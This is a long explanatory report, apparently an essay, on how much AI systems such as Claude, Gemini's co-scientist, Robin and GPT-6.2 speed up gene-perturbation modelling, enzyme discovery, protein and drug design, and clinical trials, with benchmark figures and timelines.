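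predicted activity = activity with gene A + activity with gene B − activity in untreated cells

All seven models made larger errors than this sum. By design, the sum cannot predict surprises, in which two genes together have a larger or smaller effect than their separate effects suggest. The data contained 5,035 surprises out of a possible 124,000, and the models were no better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change in the cell. When the researchers tested single genes that were not in the training data, no model consistently beat the average of all the responses in that data.

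The best predictor of those unseen genes was another simple model, trained on the same kind of experiment in a different cell line. Training on millions of undisturbed cells added little. This suggests that models need more data on how cells respond when disturbed. Laboratories can produce that data with a lot of work, so the result is more hopeful than if no kind of data had helped.

Tests of newer models gave similar results. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and three simple baselines on data from seven studies. In cells from unfamiliar donors, all nine scored above 0.9 out of 1 for the overall pattern of change, but only about a third of the 50 genes that each method predicted would change most were among the 50 that did. For new pairs of genes, the overlap was below a fifth even when the models had seen both genes before. With new drugs, two of the methods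 predicted the direction of change correctly about 81% of the time, but the changes they predicted were less than a third of the real size. A biologist looking for a cause needs to know which genes respond, and a model can get most of them wrong despite a high overall score.

The choice of score affects which method comes out best. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, tested eight methods on six datasets. When they changed how many genes one common score counted, the best method changed in 86.7% of comparisons, partly because of a statistical error that made tiny predicted effects look significant. After they allowed for this, the best method was a random forest, a fairly old and simple kind of machine learning, supplied with catalogued facts about each gene. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that some scores put the complex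 models at a disadvantage by rewarding methods that predict an uninformative average. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether the large models are better.

In *The Delta Gap* (November 2026), a trivial linear method again beat every deep-learning model tested on one large dataset. The paper also tested a method that predicts a gene's effect from the measured effects of similar genes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.211 with the real changes, but the correlation would have been 0.592 if the method had always used the most similar genes. The existing data therefore contain useful information that current models do not extract.

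Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, did better on the leukaemia data. Their model learns the effects of single genes. To predict the effect of a pair, it applies the two genes' effects in both orders and averages the results. On 111 new pairs, this was more accurate than adding the separate effects, which the seven models in the 2025 test had failed to beat. The model also did well when it had seen both the gene and the cell line before, but never together. In new cell lines, it distinguished the effects of different genes better than its rivals, but still struggled to predict how active each gene would be. Models like this can already help a laboratory decide which experiments to run first in familiar cells, but none of these tests involved whole organs or patients.

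### Claude's search for new enzymes

Language models read papers and data and suggest possible explanations, rather than simulating the cell. The CRISPR-like system that Amodei announced in September 2026 came from this kind of work. CRISPR itself and the enzymes used to copy DNA and splice genes were all found in nature, often after a scientist noticed something odd. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) explains that the company formed its biology research group in spring 2026 to make such discoveries systematic.

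The team asked Claude to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which one agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. The discovery came from a side investigation, when an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern. The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The system, which Anthropic calls ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats.

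The search ran without human intervention, but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code", according to Anthropic's technical report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Human scientists did all the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He considers such AI systems good at "grunt work" when experts direct them.

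The laboratory result is modest. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after it infected a bacterium. A virus is unlikely to make so much useless RNA, so the system probably has a function. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody has used ART to edit a gene. The hope that ART might become a gene editor is based on its resemblance to a handful of known systems, all of which can cut, copy or paste DNA.

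ART is at roughly the stage CRISPR had reached in 1995, some 18 years before scientists used CRISPR to edit human cells. The 21.5 hours of searching cover only the beginning of the research. Better tools should shorten the wait for ART, if it turns out to be useful at all.

Whether Claude was first is also in dispute. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched his team's work, which they had been sharing with Claude. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and said his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published this work. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on his team's information, though he told CNN he could not show that it had taken his work. Anthropic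 said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

Neither side has published evidence that settles the question. If Mestre's account of his own work is right, a small human team made the same discovery before Claude, so it did not require superhuman insight. Claude would still have saved time, because it went from a one-paragraph idea to a written report in less than a day.

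### Hypotheses from the published literature

Google's AI co-scientist gave an answer that biologists already knew, so they could check it immediately. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a group of agents built on Google's Gemini model. Some propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and the system ranks the ideas through simulated debates. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a problem they had worked on for years. Certain pieces of DNA move between bacteria inside virus-like particles, sometimes carrying genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the team wanted to know how the same piece could turn up in very different species.

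Their unpublished experiments had shown that the DNA packs itself into a shell and then attaches tails from different viruses. The tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter, so different tails let the DNA enter many species. After two days the co-scientist returned five hypotheses, with the correct one at the top. Penadés told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work.

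The system had a large hint. New Scientist reported that its material included a 2023 paper by the same team, which had already shown that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers assumed that the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, which held them back. The AI either ignored this assumption or never made it. That is a real contribution, and scientists often get stuck on such assumptions. But the AI did not prove its hypothesis. People had already done the experiments, and without them the right hypothesis would have been one of five plausible ones.

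Robin, a system from FutureHouse, made proposals that were tested afterwards. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) asked the system for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina to swallow and clear away waste from the light-sensing cells. It then listed drugs that might have this effect and proposed a laboratory test.

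The FutureHouse team ran the test on cells in dishes and gave Robin the data. One drug, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more. Robin proposed another experiment to find out why, and its analysis pointed to a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. In a second round, Robin suggested another ROCK blocker, ripasudil, which also worked in the dish. Doctors in Japan already prescribe ripasudil as eye drops for glaucoma.

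Robin therefore did most of the thinking in more than one full cycle, and people did the laboratory work. The project took about two and a half months from idea to submitted paper. The experiments did not show that weak waste removal causes the disease, or that ripasudil protects anyone's sight. To learn whether the drug protects sight, doctors would have to give it to patients and follow their vision, which dry macular degeneration usually damages over years.

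### Automated laboratories

If experiments limit the pace of research, the obvious remedy is to automate them, which scientists were doing before the current AI models existed. *The Automation of Science* (King et al., 2009) described Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about which yeast genes make certain enzymes and tested them itself. Automation increased the number of experiments far more than it shortened each one. Adam could start more than a thousand a day, but each lasted up to five days because the yeast had to grow.

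In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein using the contents of broken-up cells. The robots tested about 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the cost fell by 40%. The AI needed three rounds and two months to beat the previous best. The task suited it unusually well because the reactions are quick and fit in tiny wells, and researchers can compare mixtures by a single number. Studies of how a tumour spreads or a brain ages have none of these advantages.

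Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested Claude's proteins, expects the next stage to combine a general model that plans, specialist models that design molecules, and an automated laboratory that measures the molecules and returns the results. Adaptyv sells such measurements, so it has a commercial interest in this forecast. Anthropic has not reached that stage in its own laboratory. Amodei said that Claude may one day run the equipment, but "we aren't doing that today".

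### The Allen Institute and Howard Hughes partnerships

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with two large American research organisations. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is developing specialised agents with Anthropic at its Janelia campus in Virginia, which is known for inventing tools such as sensors that let scientists watch nerve cells fire. The agents will draw on records of past experiments and connect to the laboratory's instruments and analysis software. At the Allen Institute in Seattle, separate agents will work together to combine different kinds of data, keep track of known facts, model changes over time and design experiments.

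Both choices make sense given what made AlphaFold possible. The Allen Institute's maps of the mouse brain, which show where each gene is active, are the kind of shared archive that most of biology lacks. Grace Huynh, who leads AI applications there, told Goldman that the institute wants to use agents for specific tasks such as data analysis that can take months. Cool contrasted this with AlphaFold. He hopes to save time throughout daily research and leave the big discoveries to people, a more cautious aim than creating the virtual biologist described in Amodei's essay.

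Anthropic wrote that the Allen partnership would explore how to turn months of manual analysis into hours, but this was a goal, and Anthropic gave no measurements. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* (2026) reports that Anthropic also aims to make all research and development in the life sciences ten times as fast, another goal for which it gave no measurements.

| Work | Time with AI | Basis of the figure |
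|---|---|---|
| Search for new enzyme systems (Claude) | 21.5 hours | Recorded by the developer |
| Hypothesis about bacterial DNA (AI co-scientist) | 2 days | Recorded; the biologists confirmed the answer |
| Eye-disease project, including laboratory tests (Robin) | About 2.5 months | Recorded by the developer |
| Cheaper protein production (GPT-5 and robots) | 2 months to beat the previous best | Recorded by the developers |
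| Data analysis at the Allen Institute | Hours instead of months | Goal |
| All life-science research and development | A tenth of the usual time | Goal |

None of the recorded times has a control group of biologists who did the same work without AI, so they do not give a reliable speedup factor. The co-scientist case comes closest to having one, because a human team had worked on the same question for years. But much of that time went into experiments, while the AI's two days included none.

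## Designing a drug and preparing it for human trials

AI is better suited to designing a drug against a known target, such as the overactive enzyme in chronic myeloid leukaemia, than to finding the target in the first place. Researchers can test hundreds of molecules at once and find out within days or weeks whether each one attaches to a protein, and models can train on decades of such measurements. AI helps most at the start of a project, when the aim is to find a molecule that attaches to the target, and helps less as the first human trial approaches.

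### From a target to a drug candidate

Most drugs are either small molecules or proteins such as antibodies. Chemists assemble small molecules from a few dozen atoms, and patients can often swallow them. Living cells produce the proteins, which patients usually receive by injection. Designers repeat the same steps for both kinds of drug.

Researchers start from the target's shape, either measured in a laboratory or predicted by AlphaFold, and choose a place on its surface where a drug could attach and change what the target does. A generative model then proposes thousands of molecules to fit that place. Designing a protein drug usually takes two models, one to lay out the path of the protein chain through space and another to pick amino acids that should fold into that path.

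Other models estimate how well each proposed compound fits the target. Models trained on data from earlier compounds estimate whether it will dissolve, how fast the liver will break it down, and whether it will bind to the wrong proteins, such as the channels that keep the heartbeat regular. Predictions of side effects are generally less reliable than predictions of binding, because much of the harm appears only in whole organs and companies publish little about the compounds they abandon.

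The team then makes the most promising molecules and measures them. Chemists express the strength of binding as a dissociation constant, *K*, which is the concentration of drug at which half of the target molecules have a drug molecule attached. In the simplest case, at a drug concentration *C*:

share of target occupied = *C* / (*C* + *K*)

For a drug to occupy 90% of its target, *C* has to be nine times *K*. A drug whose *K* is a thousand times as high as another's therefore needs a thousand times the concentration in the body, which may be more than patients can tolerate. Researchers feed the measurements back into the models and begin the next round.

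BigHat Biosciences, a company that combines AI with an automated laboratory, went through this process with Claude in 2026. 龙 reports in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* that the team tested about 1,010 variants of its molecules in roughly ten weeks. Partway through, Claude and the researchers went back to the raw data and changed what they were measuring and how. The best variant bound more than 10 times as strongly as before. One molecule aimed at cancer cells withstood temperatures 18°C higher, and another clumped together more than 100 times more slowly. BigHat gave no figure for how long the work would have taken without Claude.

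AI also shortens the wait between steps. Each time chemists make a compound, they have to confirm its identity and purity. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes giving Claude the raw instrument files for one sample. Claude completed two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and calculated the purity at 96.4%, compared with 96.33% from the laboratory that had made the measurements. The laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on work for one of these analyses, but its finished report came four days after the first measurement, so most of the time Claude saved was time the sample spent in a queue.

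### OpenAI's protein designs

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a test of whether a general-purpose model could design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding to all five targets. For one target, an immune receptor called IL-7Rα, the model proposed how its protein might touch the receptor, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that contact.

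The protein company Onava made and tested 322 of the small proteins, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 attached to IL-17A, an inflammation signal, and only one attached to TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. The success on all five targets therefore depends on a single design for TrkA, the hardest of them.

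GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, but a specialised model then supplied the amino acids, and specialised models helped to choose which designs to test (凤凰网, *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*, 2026). The 10.9% is therefore a result for the whole combination and can't show how GPT-6.2 would have done alone.

OpenAI's other experiment began with antibodies that already worked. GPT-6.2 redesigned the loops that six nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, use to bind their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five antibodies used as medicines, 179 (66%) still bound their targets. Preserving binding is much easier than creating it, so these rates are weak evidence about design from scratch. But modifying existing antibodies may be closer to a drug company's daily work, since far more medicines are antibodies than small designed proteins.

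凤凰网 compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the developers' original 2023 paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program for designing protein shapes. Specialised tools have improved since then. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa et al., 2025) reports that on average 46% of designs bound, ranging from 10% to 100% across 12 targets. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, reported in 2025 that 68% of the small proteins from its Chai-2 model bound. For antibodies designed from scratch, a harder task, the figure was 16%, and Chai-2 produced at least one that worked for half of 52 targets.

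| Designer | Year | Part played by a general-purpose model | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | 2023 | None | 19% |
| BindCraft | 2025 | None | 46% on average |
| Chai-2 (small proteins) | 2025 | None | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | Ran specialised tools | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | Ran specialised tools | 26.7% or 35.1%, depending on the set-up |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | Ran specialised tools | Nearly 50% |
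| GPT-6.2 | 2026 | Designed the shapes itself | 10.9% |

The teams chose different targets and different thresholds for counting a design as a success, so small differences in this table are not meaningful. Large differences probably are, and GPT-6.2 was well behind the previous year's best specialised tools. A stronger model that OpenAI has not released succeeded 43.7% of the time on a computer test of building a protein around a required feature. RFdiffusion succeeded 27.8% of the time, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below that. Laboratory results for the stronger model could be quite different.

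### Claude as an operator of specialised tools

Anthropic took the opposite approach in August 2026 and let Claude use the public design programs that specialists already use. Claude chose where on each target the designs should attach, ran the programs, refined the results and picked the designs to test. It worked in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, with no scientific guidance after the opening instructions. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, with successes on 14 of the 15 targets. On RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, Claude Mythos Preview had a success rate of 40% in its best set-up, compared with 3.7% for the entrants in an earlier public competition. On a bacterial protein whose smooth surface gives a binder little to hold, none of its 90 designs clearly worked.

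Anthropic compared these rates with the 10–15% it called typical, which it calculated from Proteinbase, a public collection of designed proteins. That range is fair for the average project but low for the best ones, since BindCraft had already done much better in 2025. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a rate of nearly 50% for Mythos 5.1 across 12 targets, which is only about the same as BindCraft's. Some of Claude's designs were exceptionally good, and on three targets those from Mythos 5.1 bound ten times as strongly as the best competition entries. But the larger advance is in saving labour, because running these programs well used to take an expert days or weeks for each target, and Claude did it unattended for many targets at once.

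A higher success rate mainly saves money. If each design has an independent chance *p* of binding, the chance that at least one of *n* designs binds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 97% chance that at least one binds, a laboratory needs about 30 designs at OpenAI's rate of 10.9%, but only 5 at a rate of 50%. It can test 30 small proteins in parallel almost as quickly as 5, so the higher rate saves time mainly on difficult targets, where earlier methods might have produced nothing and forced the team to start again.

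### Why a molecule that binds is not yet a medicine

Anthropic acknowledged that small binding proteins are not a standard type of drug, and that even for antibodies and small molecules, finding a strong binder is only the first step. A molecule can bind to its target without changing what the target does, and it can also bind to many other proteins. oaoage lists specificity, stability, biological activity and safety among the properties researchers still had to test in OpenAI's designs.

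The drug then has to reach its target in the body. The stomach digests most proteins, the kidneys quickly remove small ones from the blood, and the immune system may attack a foreign protein. With a small-molecule drug, a chemist can often make it bind more strongly by adding oily parts, but these also make it harder to dissolve and more likely to stick to proteins other than its target. Improving one property tends to worsen another, which is why chemists traditionally made thousands of compounds for one drug.

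Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist who runs the AI drug company Xaira Therapeutics, said at a conference in May 2026 that companies can now design antibodies that bind a large share of the targets they try (SynBioBeta, *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big*, 2026). The next task is to design antibodies that are also stable and practical to manufacture, and the models need more data and training to do that. He didn't expect to be "pushing a button anytime soon" to get a finished drug candidate.

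Once the company has a candidate, its animal studies usually involve two species and last for weeks or months. AI can help plan these studies, but they take just as long unless regulators accept a substitute. Better safety predictions could keep dangerous molecules out of the studies. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, thinks such predictions could double the share of drugs that succeed from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder. That would increase the number of successful drugs each year without shortening any single project.

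Paperwork is easier to speed up. At Enveda, another of Anthropic's partners, chemists who worked on manufacturing had spent up to 75% of their time on documents. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and 7 that they had missed. People then needed less than 3 hours for a review that used to take more than 25, a saving of 89% (Udinmwen, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*). 龙 reports that Claude also took 4 hours to draft a regulatory document that normally takes people about 3 months. That would let a trial start sooner only if the company would otherwise have had to wait for the document, and not if the animal studies were still running.

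### Years and molecules before the first human trial

The usual benchmark for this stage comes from *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), in which Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly estimated that a typical project takes 4.5 years to get from a target to a drug candidate and another year to prepare the candidate for human trials.

AI drug companies report much shorter times. Insilico Medicine says the candidates it chose between 2021 and 2024 took 12 to 18 months each, and that its chemists made only 60 to 200 molecules per project. For rentosertib, its drug for a lung-scarring disease, it reports about 30 months from the search for a target to the first human trial. Exscientia said in 2020 that it had found a psychiatric drug, DSP-1181, in under 12 months after making about 350 compounds.

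| Project | From start to drug candidate | Molecules made | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical project | 4.5 years | About 2,500 | Eli Lilly researchers for the time; Exscientia for the number |
| Typical project, Insilico's version | 2.5–4 years | Not given | Insilico |
| Insilico's candidates, 2021–2024 | 12–18 months | 60–200 | Insilico |
| Exscientia's DSP-1181 | Under 12 months | About 350 | Exscientia and its partner |

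The companies chose both sets of figures in this comparison. Their averages cover only projects that produced a candidate, and they could choose targets with known shapes and plenty of published chemistry. DSP-1181, for instance, acts on a serotonin receptor that chemists had studied for decades. Insilico's speed also comes partly from doing much of its laboratory work in China, where contract laboratories are fast and cheap. A 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust and Boston Consulting Group more cautiously estimated the likely saving in time and cost at 25–50% for the whole stage before human trials.

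If Insilico's figures are right, adding the usual year of preparation gives 2 to 2.5 years from start to first trial, instead of 5.5. This stage would be 2.2 to 2.75 times as fast, and a patient would get the drug 3 to 3.5 years sooner. The number of molecules falls even more, by over tenfold. This could increase the number of drugs per year, because a company with the same number of chemists could run several projects where it used to run one.

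### The tenfold claim and who can use the models

Anthropic reported a much larger number in June 2026, when it launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is available only to approved users. Anthropic wrote that its protein design experts, using Mythos 5, had "accelerated aspects of the drug design process by around 10 times". The announcement doesn't specify which aspects, how long they took before, or how they were timed. Its one example is a study in which Mythos 5 ran protein design tools without help and matched or outperformed skilled people. For 9 of 14 targets, it produced designs that Anthropic thought worth investigating further.

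A tenfold gain is believable for that kind of work. If an expert takes three weeks to design proteins for a target and Claude takes two days, design is about ten times as fast. But if the laboratory then takes three weeks to make and test the proteins, the whole round falls from 42 days to 23, which is 1.8 times as fast. The preclinical work takes additional time.

The claim became broader as other people repeated it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* omits the word "aspects" and describes tools that could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. It rejects the possibility that the whole path from idea to pharmacy could speed up as much, which would cut 10 to 15 years to little more than one. It argues that faster design does little to shorten the time needed to prove that a drug works in patients, and that a drug that looks elegant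 on a screen may still miss its target, cause a dangerous side effect or be impossible to manufacture reliably.

Most researchers could not use the model for this work anyway. A system that designs better medicines could also help someone design a dangerous virus, so Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that researchers were particularly angry that this would sometimes happen without their knowledge. Anthropic then agreed to tell them. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at the company, complained that the rules would hinder people using AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic withdrew both new models completely during what the Petrie-Flom article calls a dispute with the federal government, and later restored them.

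With Fable 5.1, Anthropic's filters caught 85% fewer harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, but the company still sends requests involving life sciences research and development to its Opus models. Scientists who want to use Mythos 5.1 have to join a vetting programme that Anthropic runs with the US government, and at launch only American organisations could get access. OpenAI also vets users of Rosalind, its life sciences model, according to R&D World.

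The August protein test gives an idea of how much these limits hold researchers back. Under the same conditions, 22.6% of the designs from Opus 4.8 bound, compared with 26.7% from Mythos Preview, and only Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, an inflammation signal that several of the best-selling medicines block. A researcher who had to use Opus 4.8 lost little at that point. Mythos 5.1 reached nearly 50%, which suggests that the gap is widening.

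### Anthropic's own drug programmes

Anthropic sells a model to drug companies and also plans to do drug research itself. In April 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-month-old start-up whose staff knew how to choose targets and plan a set of drug projects. The company later announced that it would look for treatments for diseases that the industry considers unprofitable, concentrating on the early, preclinical stage.

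Anthropic also has a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed this to Reuters in September, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). He said that the final test in biology "still is and will be for a while in real lab work". A spokesperson added that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. In November the company told Business Insider that the laboratory was meant to explore how AI can support basic biology, according to 박 (2026), in *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것*. Outside laboratories do at least some of the physical work.

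Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude*, published on 27 October 2026, announced work with six organisations, including BigHat and Enveda, and the company's own programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. For Divergence Labs, which wants a new treatment for food allergy, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month with almost no help. In early tests, 20 of them could pull the antibody that causes allergic reactions off immune cells, and 3 did so better than the standard drug. At Generate Biomedicines, six scientists used Claude to redesign part of the genetic instructions for a CAR-T therapy. One version was about 70% shorter than the usual one, and immune cells carrying it made about ten times as many of the receptors they need to recognise a tumour. Bristol Myers Squibb, the largest partner, is using Claude to plan clinical trials.

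The muscular dystrophy work came with another purchase, Mithril Medicine, a company Cody Tranbarger ran alone. He used Claude to manage contracts, deliveries and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. In under 18 months he took a treatment for one form of the disease from an idea to tests in mice, with encouraging first results. This is good evidence that a very small team can run a drug project with AI, which could greatly increase the number of projects.

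The project is weaker evidence for a tenfold gain in speed. Anthropic expects the treatment to be ready for human trials at the end of 2028 at the earliest. That would be about 3.5 years from idea to first trial, 1.6 times as fast as Eli Lilly's typical 5.5 years. If trials took the average time, a drug that entered them at the end of 2028 would also just miss November 2036, the date implied by Amodei's video for investors. However, trials for rare diseases can be shorter than average. The project also began before the best current models existed, so later projects may well move faster.

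### David Ricks's criticism

Some drug makers doubted that general-purpose models could do this work. David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, said in a podcast interview that such models are "not particularly good at" solving biology or chemistry questions (Angelo, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*, March 2026). He said this was because they learn from human language and not from the language of chemistry, physics and biology. He expected more from narrow models that each solve one prediction problem, such as AlphaFold, which Eli Lilly uses.

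Nine months later, the first part of this judgement is out of date. Anthropic asked its Mythos models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a task from gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, although they had not been trained for the task and the answers were unpublished. On OpenAI's computer test of fitting small molecules to proteins, GPT-6.2 succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialised program DiffDock-L, though OpenAI warns that its models may have remembered parts of some tests. Ricks also made his judgement early. Kauderer-Abrams said in May that Opus 4.6, released in February, was the first Claude model with extensive training in biology.

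Ricks's case for narrow models has held up better. Claude designed proteins by running specialised programs, and GPT-6.2 needed specialised models to supply its amino acids and help choose its candidates. For now, general and narrow models work best together. The general model does the expert's job of choosing and running the tools, which is a more important role than Ricks allowed for.

Ricks also said that predicting the structure of a protein is "one maybe 1,000th" of the kinds of problems in drug discovery. The results since March do little to answer this objection, because most of them concern binding, one of the easiest properties to measure. The partners' work on stability, clumping and manufacturing documents has begun to address some of the other problems. None of these projects has yet tested whether a molecule is safe and effective in sick people.

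## Testing drugs in people

Human trials usually take longer than designing a drug and getting it ready to test in people, and most drugs that enter them fail. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development, out of 10 to 15 years for the whole process, and an approval rate of about 7.9% for drugs entering phase 1. AI could help people run trials faster, which would reduce the time per drug. It could also improve the drugs that enter trials, which would mainly raise the number approved per year.

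### Durations and success rates

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an American industry group, found the same 7.9% in its study of drug trials from 2011 to 2020 and broke the figure down by phase.

| Stage | Average time | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |
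| All stages | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

Estimates of the total time differ because researchers include different drugs and measure between different start and end points. A few very slow drugs also pull the average above the median. Cancer drugs take longer than most and are less likely to succeed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases and a less than 5% chance that a drug gets through all of them.

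Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 52 reach phase 2 and 15 reach phase 3. Phase 2 has the highest failure rate because it is usually the first test of whether acting on the target helps patients. By then the company has spent about six years on trials. If it has to start again with another target, patients wait for the second attempt as well. A higher success rate could therefore give patients the first good treatment for their disease sooner, even if every trial took as long as before.

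### What fills the years

A trial ends only after the last patient to join has completed the follow-up, so its length is roughly:

preparation + recruitment + follow-up of one patient + analysis

The table divides a phase 3 trial of average length, 40 months, into its parts. The example is a drug whose benefit doctors measure after one year. The split is illustrative, and real trials vary widely.

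| Part | Length | What takes the time | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 8 months | Paperwork: trial plan, contracts, ethics approval | Draft documents, compare hospitals |
| Recruitment | 14 months | Finding patients who qualify and agree | Search health records |
| Follow-up of the last patient | 12 months | Waiting for the outcome | Very little |
| Analysis | 6 months | Checking data, writing the report | Find errors, draft the report |

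Well-funded companies can already do better than this. Boehringer Ingelheim tested nerandomilast, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, on 1,177 patients in 36 countries, according to the medical journal AJMC (2025). The company began recruiting in the second half of 2022 and announced the main result about two years later, in September 2024. It followed each patient for 52 weeks, so about half of that time was spent waiting for the last patients to finish.

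Between phases, a company has to study the results, raise money, agree on the next trial with regulators and make more of the drug. Insilico Medicine presented the phase 2a results for its lung drug, rentosertib, in May 2025 and announced phase 3 in July 2026. That 14-month gap was longer than the 12 weeks each patient had spent taking the drug.

The COVID-19 vaccines showed how far such gaps can shrink. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine to the first volunteers in April 2020 and had emergency authorisation in the United States by December, after a main trial with more than 43,000 people. The companies overlapped the trial phases. Infections were also so common that enough cases appeared in the comparison group within months, which would not happen with a slow or rare disease.

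### AI in recruitment and report writing

Recruitment is slow partly because hospital staff have to read long medical records to see who meets a trial's conditions. In *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models*, Ozan Unlu and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 4,476 candidates for a heart-failure trial in Boston into two groups. Staff screened one group with the help of a language model and the other without it. They found 458 eligible patients with AI and 284 without, and 35 patients from the AI group joined the trial, compared with 19 from the other.

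This is unusually good evidence, because most claims about AI in trials have no control group. But it comes from one hospital system, and few patients joined. If recruitment became 1.8 times as fast everywhere, the 14 months in the table would fall to about 8, and the whole trial would take 34 months instead of 40. AI also cannot make eligible patients agree to take part, and in Boston most did not join.

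Drug companies also use software to choose hospitals for trials, but few published studies measure how much time it saves. Equipment and habit also slow trials down. In a reader discussion at Asimov Press, a participant who had interviewed a trial organiser said that sponsors are reluctant to accept cheaper trial designs. The same participant thought that remote monitoring needs better devices more than better software, because no wearable device can yet replace most tests of blood and other body fluids.

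Anthropic's largest claim is about report writing. Its founders' letter to investors, quoted in *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026), says the company's work can cut the time to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". These reports describe a trial's methods and results in detail for the regulator. Much of the text follows a standard form, so the claim is plausible for a first draft, which people still have to check.

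Even if the final report took minutes, trials would not become much shorter. If a report takes three months after each of the three phases, saving all nine months would cut BIO's average of 10.5 years by about 7%. The real saving is probably smaller, because a company knows the main result before the report is written and can start planning the next phase. If only the phase 3 report causes a delay, the saving is three months, or about 2%.

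### How AI-discovered drugs have done

Researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published the best-known comparison in 2024. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023, and 21 of them (87.5%) had succeeded, compared with 40–65% in the past. The phase 2 success rate was about 40%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports the same rates from the data company PitchBook, which said the phase 2 figure came from only 10 completed trials.

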